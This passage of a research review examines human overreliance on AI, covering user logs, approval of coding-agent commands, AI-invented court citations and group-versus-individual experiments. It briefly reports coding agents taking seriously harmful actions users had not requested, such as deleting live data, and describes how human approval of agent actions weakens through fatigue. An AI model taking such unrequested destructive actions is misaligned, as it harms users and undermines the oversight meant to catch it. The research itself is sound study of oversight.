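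Poor incentives are unlikely to fully explain overreliance. Paying people for accuracy only partly reduced it in the puzzle experiments, and the tutors accepted about 70% of GPT-4's wrong labels on a task from their own field. But a few cents matter much less to people than their professional reputation, and no student's education depended on the tutors' answers.

### Checking in ordinary use

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of bored volunteers, because people are doing things they chose to do. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published several analyses of such records. One of them, *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. An AI model labelled whether the user showed certain behaviours in each conversation. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checked facts or claims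 in 8.7%.

In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but evaluated the results less. They checked facts in 5.5% of these conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, and questioned Claude's reasoning in 13.0%, compared with 16.2%. This fits the idea that people check less when an answer looks finished. Anthropic also offers two less worrying explanations: factual accuracy may matter less in these tasks, and users may test the results somewhere else. Someone who asks for a program, for example, can run it to see whether it works.

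These figures don't measure overreliance, because the analysis didn't record whether Claude was right. Some conversations, such as requests for a birthday poem, contain nothing that needs checking. In others, the user may have looked up a claim in another window or already known it was true. So the share of conversations in which people checked something is probably well above 8.7%, but the logs can't show how far above.

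Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, from September 2026, gives some idea of the checking that the logs don't record. An AI interviewer asked 129 people who had signed up for Anthropic's courses about their recent work with Claude. Of these, 51% described checking its output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI. The figure is probably too high for users in general, because these people had chosen to learn how to use AI well and were describing their own habits.

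Sixty-two of them mentioned something that made checking difficult. The most common obstacle was not knowing enough about the subject, although Anthropic had expected a lack of time. In the survey of knowledge workers, too, more people mentioned difficulty inspecting the answer than lack of time. Some people without technical training had let Claude guide them through building software, and couldn't tell good code from bad. This limits how much expertise can protect people in practice. A good accountant may be hard to fool about accounts, but may be using AI mainly for legal letters and spreadsheet code.

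Bad experiences may teach people to check. Interviewees gave 18 accounts of missing one of Claude's errors, and half the people who gave one said the experience had changed how they worked. Some now made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation. But people can only learn this way if they discover the error, and they don't always discover it.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents leave a clearer record of people's decisions because they can ask for permission before they act. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may ask to run a command that deletes a file, and the user can approve or reject it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests.

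A high approval rate doesn't by itself show overreliance, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user rejects all 20, along with 10 harmless ones. A careless user rejects 30 commands at random, including, on average, 0.6 dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of all commands, but overreliance, measured as the share of dangerous commands approved, is zero for the careful user and averages 97% for the careless one.

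Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Reading one plan may be a better use of time than reading dozens of separate commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates doesn't prove they read commands less carefully.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one, so that researchers would know which request was dangerous. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, an overreliance rate of 86.4%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They seem to have stopped reading the requests because so many had been harmless.

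The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and they weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at risk might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support replacing manual approval with an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but that comparison doesn't show how often it would block harmless ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

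Anthropic also searched sessions from real projects, all flagged by its safety systems, for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live system. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. So some users allowed seriously harmful actions even when they had something to lose. But the figures don't show how many harmful requests users rejected, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

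Some users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. That could look like growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

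Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. This makes sense, but an interruption isn't always a sign of careful oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The records show that approving fewer actions doesn't have to mean less oversight, but not whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes.

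### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have expertise and strong reasons to check, since courts can punish them for misleading filings. They have also had plenty of warning about AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that a US judge had already sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over cases invented by ChatGPT.

A more recent case shows that even a warning about a specific document may not be enough. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted reworking the brief with generative AI without checking the citations. The lawyer also submitted a new version without the quotation marks, but it still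 described the cases falsely.

The lawyer's first failure looks like ordinary overreliance. The second is harder to classify, because by then the lawyer knew the AI's work was unreliable. Perhaps the lawyer was in a hurry, or didn't want to lose an argument that depended on the false descriptions. Either way, neither legal training nor the attention of a court and an opponent led to a proper check.

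Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that generative AI invented, usually fake citations. According to the company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. This shows that the problem is common enough to trouble courts around the world, but the database can't be used to calculate a rate because it doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. It also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing.

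Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI either. The cases in the database would be about 1% of the total if there were 200,000 such filings, and about 0.01% if there were 20 million. The number is probably growing quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students and graduates working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More cases could mean that people are using AI more, checking it less, or getting caught more often.

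Hicks also notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Legal training may well protect against invented citations, but to show this, we would need to know how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file and how many self-represented people file.

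## Do groups rely on AI more than individuals do?

Experiments comparing groups with individuals have had conflicting results. The largest found that groups accepted more of an AI's wrong advice than people working alone did. An older flight-simulator experiment found no clear difference, and a small recent experiment with an imitation chatbot found that groups were harder to mislead.

### Predicting reoffending together

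*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested 326 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants predicted whether defendants from a Florida county would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw eight facts, such as age, race, earlier crimes and current charge. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial model that many US states have used in criminal justice.

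Everyone began with eight practice defendants and learned after each prediction whether that person had reoffended. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, so participants had seen it get three wrong. Their own predictions were about as accurate, averaging 63%.

They then judged six more defendants without feedback. Ninety-three people did this alone. The others joined online groups of three and discussed each defendant in a chatroom, where an automatic message at the top showed COMPAS's prediction. A group could move on only when all its members had chosen the same answer. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction.

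| | Individuals (93) | Groups (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 60% | 73% |
| Overreliance | 53% | 68% |
| Underreliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The differences in reliance, overreliance and underreliance are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in accuracy could easily be.

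Accuracy hardly changed because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants the researchers had chosen. For every 100 predictions, groups gained about seven correct answers by accepting more of its correct advice and lost about six by accepting more of its wrong advice. Whether this extra deference helped would depend on the model's accuracy. If the same rates held, groups would gain about ten correct answers and lose three with a model that was right 80% of the time, but gain about five and lose nine with one that was right 40% of the time.

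The groups may have behaved reasonably. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without AI were right only 47.5% of the time. Copying COMPAS every time would have given about 57% correct answers, slightly more than the individuals got and almost as many as the groups. By Guo and colleagues' standard, which is whether deferring made sense given the information available, the individuals' greater independence didn't help them. Participants couldn't have known this, though, because in practice they had done as well as the model.

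In the pilot, people without AI agreed with COMPAS's predictions 42.3% of the time. Given their accuracy, this implies they gave the same wrong answer as COMPAS on about 44% of the defendants it got wrong. Individuals who saw its advice gave the same wrong answer on 53%, so the advice seems to have added only about 9 percentage points to the baseline.

Chiang and colleagues didn't test any groups without AI, so there is no such baseline for groups. Two or three people discussing a defendant might talk each other into a wrong prediction even without AI.

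Some of the increase could come from combining opinions. If three people each independently accept wrong advice 53% of the time, a majority will accept it about 54% of the time. That is far below 68%, so the discussion or the need to agree probably mattered too. For example, some groups used COMPAS to break ties.

### Confidence, credit and diversity

When they correctly rejected COMPAS's advice, group members were more confident than individuals, averaging 4.09 versus 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups didn't follow the model blindly.

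Perhaps groups mostly rejected advice in the easier cases. Everyone had to agree before a group could overrule COMPAS, so members might have dropped hesitant objections during the discussion. In one chat, a member disagreed with the model because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed. A person working alone could overrule the model on a hunch, which would lower individuals' average confidence. The difference was also barely statistically significant.

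After the six predictions, participants learned which were correct and used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame. For correct decisions, individuals gave COMPAS about 45% of the credit and group members gave it about 32%. Chiang and colleagues report that group members gave the AI more credit because they compared each figure with an equal share. They set that share at 50% for individuals and 33% for group members, counting all of a person's teammates as one party.

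 When the decision was wrong, individuals and group members gave the AI similar shares of the blame, relative to an equal split.

The researchers also looked at whether differing outlooks within a group made a difference. A few days earlier, each participant had judged eight defendants without AI. These defendants were nearly identical except for their race and whether the charge was a felony or a less serious misdemeanour, so the answers showed how much each person treated race or a felony charge as a sign of risk. The researchers counted a group as diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in clearly different directions.

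The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, the same as the average for individuals, while the other 79 groups followed it 75% of the time. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this exploratory comparison.

Group size may also have affected the result. A group counted as diverse only if all its members differed from one another, which is more likely in a pair than in a group of three. Most of the diverse groups were therefore probably pairs, and pairs may have relied on COMPAS less for reasons other than diversity.

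Groups may have been fairer than individuals in one respect, because their accuracy differed less by race. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants correctly, while groups judged 57% and 59% correctly. This is surprising because groups followed COMPAS more, and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants. But accuracy was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals clearly differed, so the result needs to be replicated.

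### How far the COMPAS result can be trusted

Chiang and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the difference in overall reliance is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's weaker points are who ended up in each condition and how unusual the groups were.

Of the 93 individuals, 22 were supposed to join a group but waited more than five minutes without finding one. By the end, 43 of the 92 groups had only two members, because someone had left or the software had removed them for inactivity. The comparison is therefore not fully randomized. But in the practice round, the people who worked alone and those who worked in groups had been about equally accurate and had relied on COMPAS to a similar degree.

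Removing inactive people from the groups could even have hidden part of the effect, since people who pay little attention may also tend to accept whatever the AI recommends.

The groups consisted of anonymous strangers with no training in criminal justice, who typed to each other for a few minutes and never interacted again. Colleagues may know whose judgement to trust, but they may also care more about how others will react to an objection. COMPAS couldn't answer questions or justify its predictions, which were only slightly more accurate than chance for these defendants.

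### A second person in the cockpit

Aircraft usually have two pilots, partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person also catches a computer's mistakes. The paper's title refers to "crews", but the participants were 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs, according to Skitka's report to NASA.

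The study used the same flight simulator and computerised aid as Skitka's earlier experiment, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" flew the plane and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either measure.

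Pairs should have missed far fewer events than individuals if both people had watched as carefully as someone alone. An average of 1.85 misses out of six is about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An improvement that large would probably have shown up in the results. Either the students watched less carefully in pairs, or they tended to miss the same events. The multiplication problems must have taken some of the co-pilots' attention, so the result doesn't show that company made people lazy.

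With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka's experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 17 percentage points, or one error in six. It could easily have missed a smaller effect in either direction. Its finding of no difference is therefore compatible with the COMPAS experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which overreliance was 15 points higher in groups than in individuals.

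The two experiments also involved different kinds of group decision. A co-pilot who noticed a problem could alert the pilot, but the pair didn't have to discuss every event or reach agreement, and only the pilot could act. A parallel NASA study tested professional pilots, but only in two-person crews, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse alone.

### Logic puzzles with an imitation chatbot

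In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues used a setup closer to the way people use generative AI. They gave 19 logic puzzles to master's students in Italy, 22 of whom worked alone while the others worked in groups of four. An interface that looked like a GPT chatbot gave an answer to each puzzle and a written reason for it. The researchers had scripted all the answers, 13 right and six wrong, and made the first nine right to build trust.

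Everyone had a minute to answer each puzzle privately before seeing the AI's answer. People working alone then had two minutes to consider the advice and give a final answer. "AI-first" groups saw the advice and discussed it for two minutes. "Group-first" groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, then had another minute to revise it with the AI's help.

| | Correct final answers |
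|---|---|
| AI by itself | 68.4% |
| Individuals with AI | 69.1% |
| Group-first groups with AI | 75.0% |
| AI-first groups with AI | 78.9% |

Natali and colleagues report that groups showed significantly less automation bias than individuals, using a measure that matches the stricter definition of overreliance. The groups therefore seem to have been harder to mislead. Groups and individuals did not differ clearly in how often they stuck to a wrong answer after right advice.

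However, the evidence is thin. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics imply seven. Seven groups facing six wrong answers each would make only 42 decisions. The measure also excludes cases where the group was initially wrong, so if groups started out right about half the time, the finding depends on roughly 20 decisions.

Groups and individuals also didn't have equivalent starting answers. For AI-first groups, the researchers combined the four members' private answers, giving more weight to confident ones. When the combined answer was right, several members had often reached it independently, so the AI would have had to mislead all of them. An individual who started out right may have made a lucky guess. This extra support for right answers could make groups harder to mislead, which would be a real advantage even if each member was as inclined to defer to the AI as someone working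 alone.

The paper's figures for the group-first groups don't support the abstract's stronger claim that discussion with peers is the most powerful booster of human performance. Discussion reduced the errors in the members' combined answers from 38 to 32. The AI's advice, with another minute to talk, then reduced them to about 19, removing about twice as many errors as the first discussion did.

### Pairs planning trips and products

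Other experiments have tested pairs with AI but can't show whether pairs accept more wrong answers than individuals. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) asked 128 pairs to choose the most efficient of ten travel routes. Each person first chose a route alone, and the pair discussed their choices in a chat. They then saw a recommendation from a non-generative AI route planner and agreed on a final answer. The AI was right on two of the three tasks. Nobody used the AI alone, so the pairs can't be compared with individuals.

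Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's study does show that a pair's reliance on AI can depend heavily on the task. Some pairs had exact information about conditions such as traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities. The pairs with uncertain information relied on AI less, although the researchers had thought uncertainty might make people rely on it more.

| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
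|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 65% | 43% |
| Final answer correct | 91% | 51% |
| Time from AI's advice to final answer | 91 seconds | 108 seconds |

Pairs with exact information were wrong on 9% of tasks, while the AI was wrong on 33%, so their overreliance (the share of its wrong advice they accepted) was at most about 27%. Pairs with uncertain information would have done better by always following the AI. They agreed with it on 43% of tasks although it was right on 67%, so they must have rejected at least a third of its correct advice.

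This fits poorly with a suggestion by Chiang and colleagues that groups accept an AI's recommendation when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions. Pairs with uncertain information probably had such opinions more often, yet they still decided for themselves. Perhaps they reasoned that the AI's recommendation was based on the same unreliable information. They had also discussed their own choices before seeing the recommendation, which may have mattered.

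A much larger experiment used real generative AI and included people working alone. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders.

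AI provided some of the benefits of working with a colleague. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but proposals made with AI were more balanced. People who used AI also reported more positive feelings about the work.

It is less clear whether AI also raised objections as a colleague would. Dell'Acqua and colleagues looked at the stages of the work separately and found that AI mainly helped people come up with better ideas and did little to help them choose among those ideas. People's own judgement still mattered in picking the most promising ones.

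The experiment was not designed to measure overreliance, because a new product proposal has no correct answer. Comparing pairs with individuals on how much AI-written text they kept would give some idea of the text's influence, as Welzel and Vincent's comparison did for writing about a short story. But a pair that kept more text might have been less critical, or might have asked for better text in the first place.

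Research on how people understand AI has a similar limitation. *Better Together?* (2024) compared eight focus groups with 12 individuals to see how explanations helped people who knew little about AI to debate whether public institutions should use a system. Deciding whether to adopt a system is different from deciding whether to accept one of its answers, so the study doesn't show how often groups or individuals rely on AI.

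### Do the results agree?

The results don't agree, and the experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

| Study | Kind of AI | Group size | How groups decided | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Predictive model | 2 or 3 | Everyone had to agree | More overreliance, less underreliance |
| Skitka et al. | Automated flight aid | 2 | Both watched, pilot acted | No clear difference |
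| Natali and colleagues | Imitation chatbot with scripted answers | 4 | One joint answer after discussion | Less overreliance, on the stricter definition |
| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | Route planner, not generative | 2 | Both had to agree | No individuals using AI alone |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Generative AI | 2 | Joint proposal | Measured quality, not overreliance |

The COMPAS experiment deserves the most weight because it had far more groups than the puzzle experiment and could detect smaller differences than the flight experiment. It is good evidence that strangers who must agree on a hard prediction will defer to a predictive model more than a person deciding alone would. Extending that conclusion to other tasks and kinds of AI is much riskier.

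The conflict with the puzzle experiment may come partly from differing definitions. Chiang and colleagues used the plain definition, which includes wrong answers that a group would have reached anyway. Natali and colleagues used a stricter one that excludes those answers. Groups could therefore do worse than individuals on one measure and better on the other, even in the same experiment.

The tasks may matter too. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can often show the others why the AI's answer is wrong by pointing to the number that breaks the pattern, but a group predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can't prove the answer through discussion. The puzzle groups had also committed to private answers before they saw any advice, while the COMPAS groups saw the prediction from the start. A difference in how much people needed the AI is a less likely explanation, because in both experiments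 the AI was roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than people were without it.

The only figures here on accepting wrong answers from generative AI come from about seven groups of students, whose chatbot couldn't respond to questions or objections. A better test would compare individuals and groups, each with and without a live chatbot, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues have already done with hundreds of experienced professionals. It would include some tasks where researchers know which of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and record each person's private answer before and after the discussion. This would show whether colleagues catch an AI's mistakes or make each other more likely to accept them.

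## What could make a group more deferential than its members?

The way a group settles disagreements can lead it to accept more of an AI's wrong answers than its members would accept alone, even if nobody becomes lazier, more trusting or more afraid to disagree. It is worth using simple arithmetic to work out how much of the extra deference this can explain before turning to psychology.

### Votes and tiebreakers

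In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, individuals accepted 53% of COMPAS's wrong predictions and groups accepted 68%. A simple illustrative model, which doesn't come from their paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose group members are like the people who worked alone, so each rejects a wrong prediction with probability 0.47. Suppose also that they decide independently and change their minds only to settle a disagreement.

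If a group of three goes with the majority, it accepts a wrong prediction when at least two members do. All three accept it with probability 0.53³ = 0.149, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.53² × 0.47 = 0.396. The total is 54.5%, hardly more than the 53% for one person.

A pair has no majority when its members disagree. If it then uses COMPAS's prediction to break the tie, it rejects a wrong prediction only when both members reject it. If each member independently rejects a wrong prediction with probability 0.47, the pair accepts one with probability 1 − 0.47² = 77.9%.

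The experiment had 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Across all 92 groups, the model predicts average overreliance of (49 × 54.5% + 43 × 77.9%) ÷ 92 = 65%, close to the 68% observed.

The same calculation works for underreliance, which means rejecting COMPAS's correct predictions. Individuals rejected 37% of them. A group of three that decides by majority would reject 0.37³ + 3 × 0.37² × 0.63 = 30.9%, and a pair that follows COMPAS when its members disagree would reject 0.37² = 13.7%. The predicted average over all the groups is 23%, and the observed figure was 24%.

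The predictions depend heavily on how groups settle disagreements.

| How groups settle disagreements | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Threes vote, pairs follow COMPAS | 65% | 23% |
| Threes vote, pairs go either way equally often | 54% | 34% |
| All groups follow COMPAS | 84% | 9% |
| Whoever is right convinces the others | 21% | 9% |
| Observed | 68% | 24% |

The first rule fits well, but that doesn't prove that groups used it, because a mixture of other rules could give similar totals. Decisions also had to be unanimous, so a majority couldn't simply overrule a stubborn member.

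One result counts against the simplest version of the model, which predicts that pairs would follow COMPAS about 83% of the time overall. The 13 groups whose members had clearly different outlooks, most of them probably pairs, followed COMPAS only 60% of the time.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because everyone in a group judged the same defendant and some defendants are more misleading than others. Members would agree more often than the model assumes, so they would have fewer ties to break. In the model, the members of a pair disagree about half of COMPAS's wrong predictions. If they disagreed about only 30%, a pair would accept 68% of the wrong predictions instead of 78%, and predicted overreliance for all the groups would fall to about 60%.

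The chat messages show that some groups used COMPAS as a tiebreaker. In one discussion, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he wouldn't. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, who wasn't sure, went along with the others. This group had three members, so tiebreaking wasn't limited to pairs. Chiang and colleagues give examples of such messages but no count, so we can't tell how common they were.

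That exchange could also be an example of conformity, because the first member gave up an opinion without hearing an argument against it. Chiang and colleagues noticed that some members reposted COMPAS's prediction during the discussion. They suggest that others may have seen them as defending the AI and felt pressure to agree. It's a reasonable guess, but without a record of members' private opinions, we can't tell whether they were persuaded or only went along with the group.

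A group does much better if one member who sees the AI's error can convince everyone else. Three people like those in the experiment would then accept a wrong answer only when all of them missed the error, which would happen 15% of the time (0.53³). Such persuasion is more realistic for the logic puzzles Natali and colleagues used than for predictions about reoffending.

Voting, by contrast, exaggerates whatever most members already tend to do. If each person accepts 30% of an AI's wrong answers, a group of three voting by majority accepts only 22%. But if each person accepts 80%, as Shaw and Nave found among people who consulted a chatbot about a puzzle, the group accepts 90%. Adding people is therefore a poor safeguard against errors that most of them would miss.

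### When everyone reads the same answer

Groups are useful in large part because their members make independent mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba explain that random errors tend to cancel out when people combine independent opinions. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), for a majority vote to improve on individual judgement, each person must be right more often than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated.

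Sharing an AI can break the second condition. Suppose three analysts estimate a company's costs without AI. One may misread a table, another may forget about tax, and the third may get it right, so their mistakes look different when they compare notes. If all three read the same AI summary and it leaves out tax, they may all do the same. This can happen even if nobody trusts the AI more than before, as long as they all rely on it at the same time.

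Copying the same AI can make a group less accurate even while it makes each member more accurate. If three people each answer about 75% of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they all copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person improves from 75% to 80%, but the group falls from 84% to 80%, because they now share the same errors and three copies of one answer contain no more information than one. A group of five would fall from 90% to 80%.

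People don't usually copy everything the AI says, but the problem can persist even when they rely on it only partly. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Each is then right 78% of the time overall, which is better than working alone. The majority is right on 97% of the questions the AI gets right but only 22% of those it gets wrong, or 82% overall, slightly below the 84% it managed without AI.

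These numbers are invented, but research from before ChatGPT found something similar. According to Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Fügener and colleagues reported in 2021 that AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each person. Smaller groups benefited from AI, while larger ones could perform worse with it. We would expect this if larger groups have more independent knowledge to lose.

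Whether AI increases shared errors may depend on when people use it. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their AI was a predictive model that estimated the probability of cancer. In the first of two experiments, people had its help during training, during the diagnostic task, during both or not at all. Help during training made people more accurate, even when they later worked without AI, but it was also associated with more shared errors than help during the task.

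In the second experiment, people who had the AI's help early in the diagnostic task later did better without it and shared fewer errors. So using the same AI doesn't always make people think alike. The novices made their diagnoses individually, though, so the experiments show what would happen if a hospital pooled separate opinions, but not what happens when people discuss a case.

Agreement can also mislead a group if its members don't realise where it came from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. Three managers might each ask the same chatbot for a sales forecast before a meeting and arrive with similar figures. If nobody mentions the chatbot, the figures look like independent estimates that support one another. A group that consults a chatbot together at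 least knows that it has only one source.

### Do people work less hard beside an AI?

Social loafing could make a group more deferential if each member left the checking to someone else. Research on groups without AI suggests that people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their contribution, when the task doesn't matter much to them, and when a co-worker performs well. A capable AI could be that co-worker, even for someone working alone.

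In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this with 42 students who looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received images that a robot arm seemed to have already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged, and the supposed system wasn't generative AI. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task and then missed five.

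Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, missing about 15%, while students who worked after the robot found 3.3, missing 34%. Both groups searched the same images, so this comparison has the baseline that many studies of overreliance lack.

The students who worked with the robot seemed to try as hard as the others. The images were blurred, and students had to move a small window over them with the mouse to see each part clearly, so the researchers could record what they looked at. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and said they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

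That would explain the results, but the experiment didn't measure attention, and loafing isn't the only possible cause. By the time the robot failed, students working with it had searched 240 images without finding a defect it had missed, so they may have learned not to expect one. A person checking the output of a reliable machine could learn the same thing without thinking of the machine as a teammate. The evidence is also statistically weak. The researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, and a test for a difference in either direction would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

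An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis found no loafing in people's performance. Participants filled about as many gift bags with cotton balls when they worked with a human or robot partner as when they worked alone. But they tended to report the least effort when they worked with the robot.

The evidence of loafing is better for pairs of human inspectors. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment in which one person checked the quality of chemical products after a partner who made almost no mistakes. Over time, the second person checked less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone. The partner's reliability seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, another study of double inspection, notes that earlier research found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make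 people work harder.

If people treat AI the same way, they will loaf more as it improves. A second check would then be weakest when the first inspector is so good that everyone has stopped worrying.

All these experiments paired one person with one partner, so they can't show whether people who share an AI with human colleagues check it even less. The closest test with generative AI is a small brainstorming experiment by Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*. Twenty-four people at a Japanese university suggested ways to attract customers or visitors to places such as a café or a library. They typed their ideas in a chat for 15 minutes, and in some rounds could ask GPT-4o mini for suggestions.

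People in groups of three came up with an average of 17.4 ideas per group without AI and 8.1 with it. In the groups with AI, people wrote about 40% of the ideas, so the total was probably around 20. The AI seems to have mostly replaced human ideas instead of adding to them. Independent raters found no clear difference in the quality of the human ideas.

In a separate comparison, people contributed 4.3 ideas each when their group shared the AI and 6.6 when they had it to themselves. This result matters more here because it compares shared with solitary use. Kamada and colleagues suggest that groups rely more on AI and that their members put in less effort.

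One problem with this explanation is that people rated their own effort about equally in the group (5.6 out of 7) and alone (5.8). Another is that everyone did the rounds in the same order, first in a group without AI, then twice in a group with AI, and finally alone with AI. Between the two rounds in a group with AI, the average rose from 2.7 to 4.3 ideas each, although the set-up hadn't changed. The further rise to 6.6 could therefore come from practice or easier topics as much as from working alone. It could also be chance.

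The order of the rounds is less of a problem for the comparison between groups with and without AI. Practice would have helped people produce more ideas in the second round, when they had AI, but they produced fewer. Boredom might have reduced the number, though. Suggesting fewer ideas also isn't the same as failing to check an answer, because someone who sees twelve good suggestions from an AI may have nothing to add.

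Other work on loafing with generative AI is suggestive at best. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which group members choose how much effort to make and whether to use AI. In the model, AI can leave members with no incentive to make any effort, even if it is barely useful. This shows that the situation is possible but not that it is common. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, some people reported loafing in video calls, and this varied with how the interface displayed an AI agent.

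### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also go wrong by failing to use what their members know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which each person gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point to a wrong choice, and members can find the best one only by combining the rest. Groups often fail because they spend too much time on facts everyone knows, or because they vote on their first impressions.

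An AI could make this worse if it recommended the choice that the shared facts favoured. The recommendation would confirm members' first impressions and give them less reason to mention a fact that didn't fit. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 81 teams of students and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5.

The teams had to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. The right candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Participants spent ten minutes memorising the facts they received, named the candidate they preferred, and then met face to face. They knew that each of them had information the others lacked.

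Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot that knew every fact, so it recommended the right candidate. The rest had two people and a chatbot that knew only what the third person would have known, and it recommended a wrong candidate. Nobody told the teams how much the chatbot knew.

| | Three people, no AI | Three people, fully informed AI | Two people, partly informed AI |
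|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |

(The second row leaves out some teams, so it doesn't quite match the first.)

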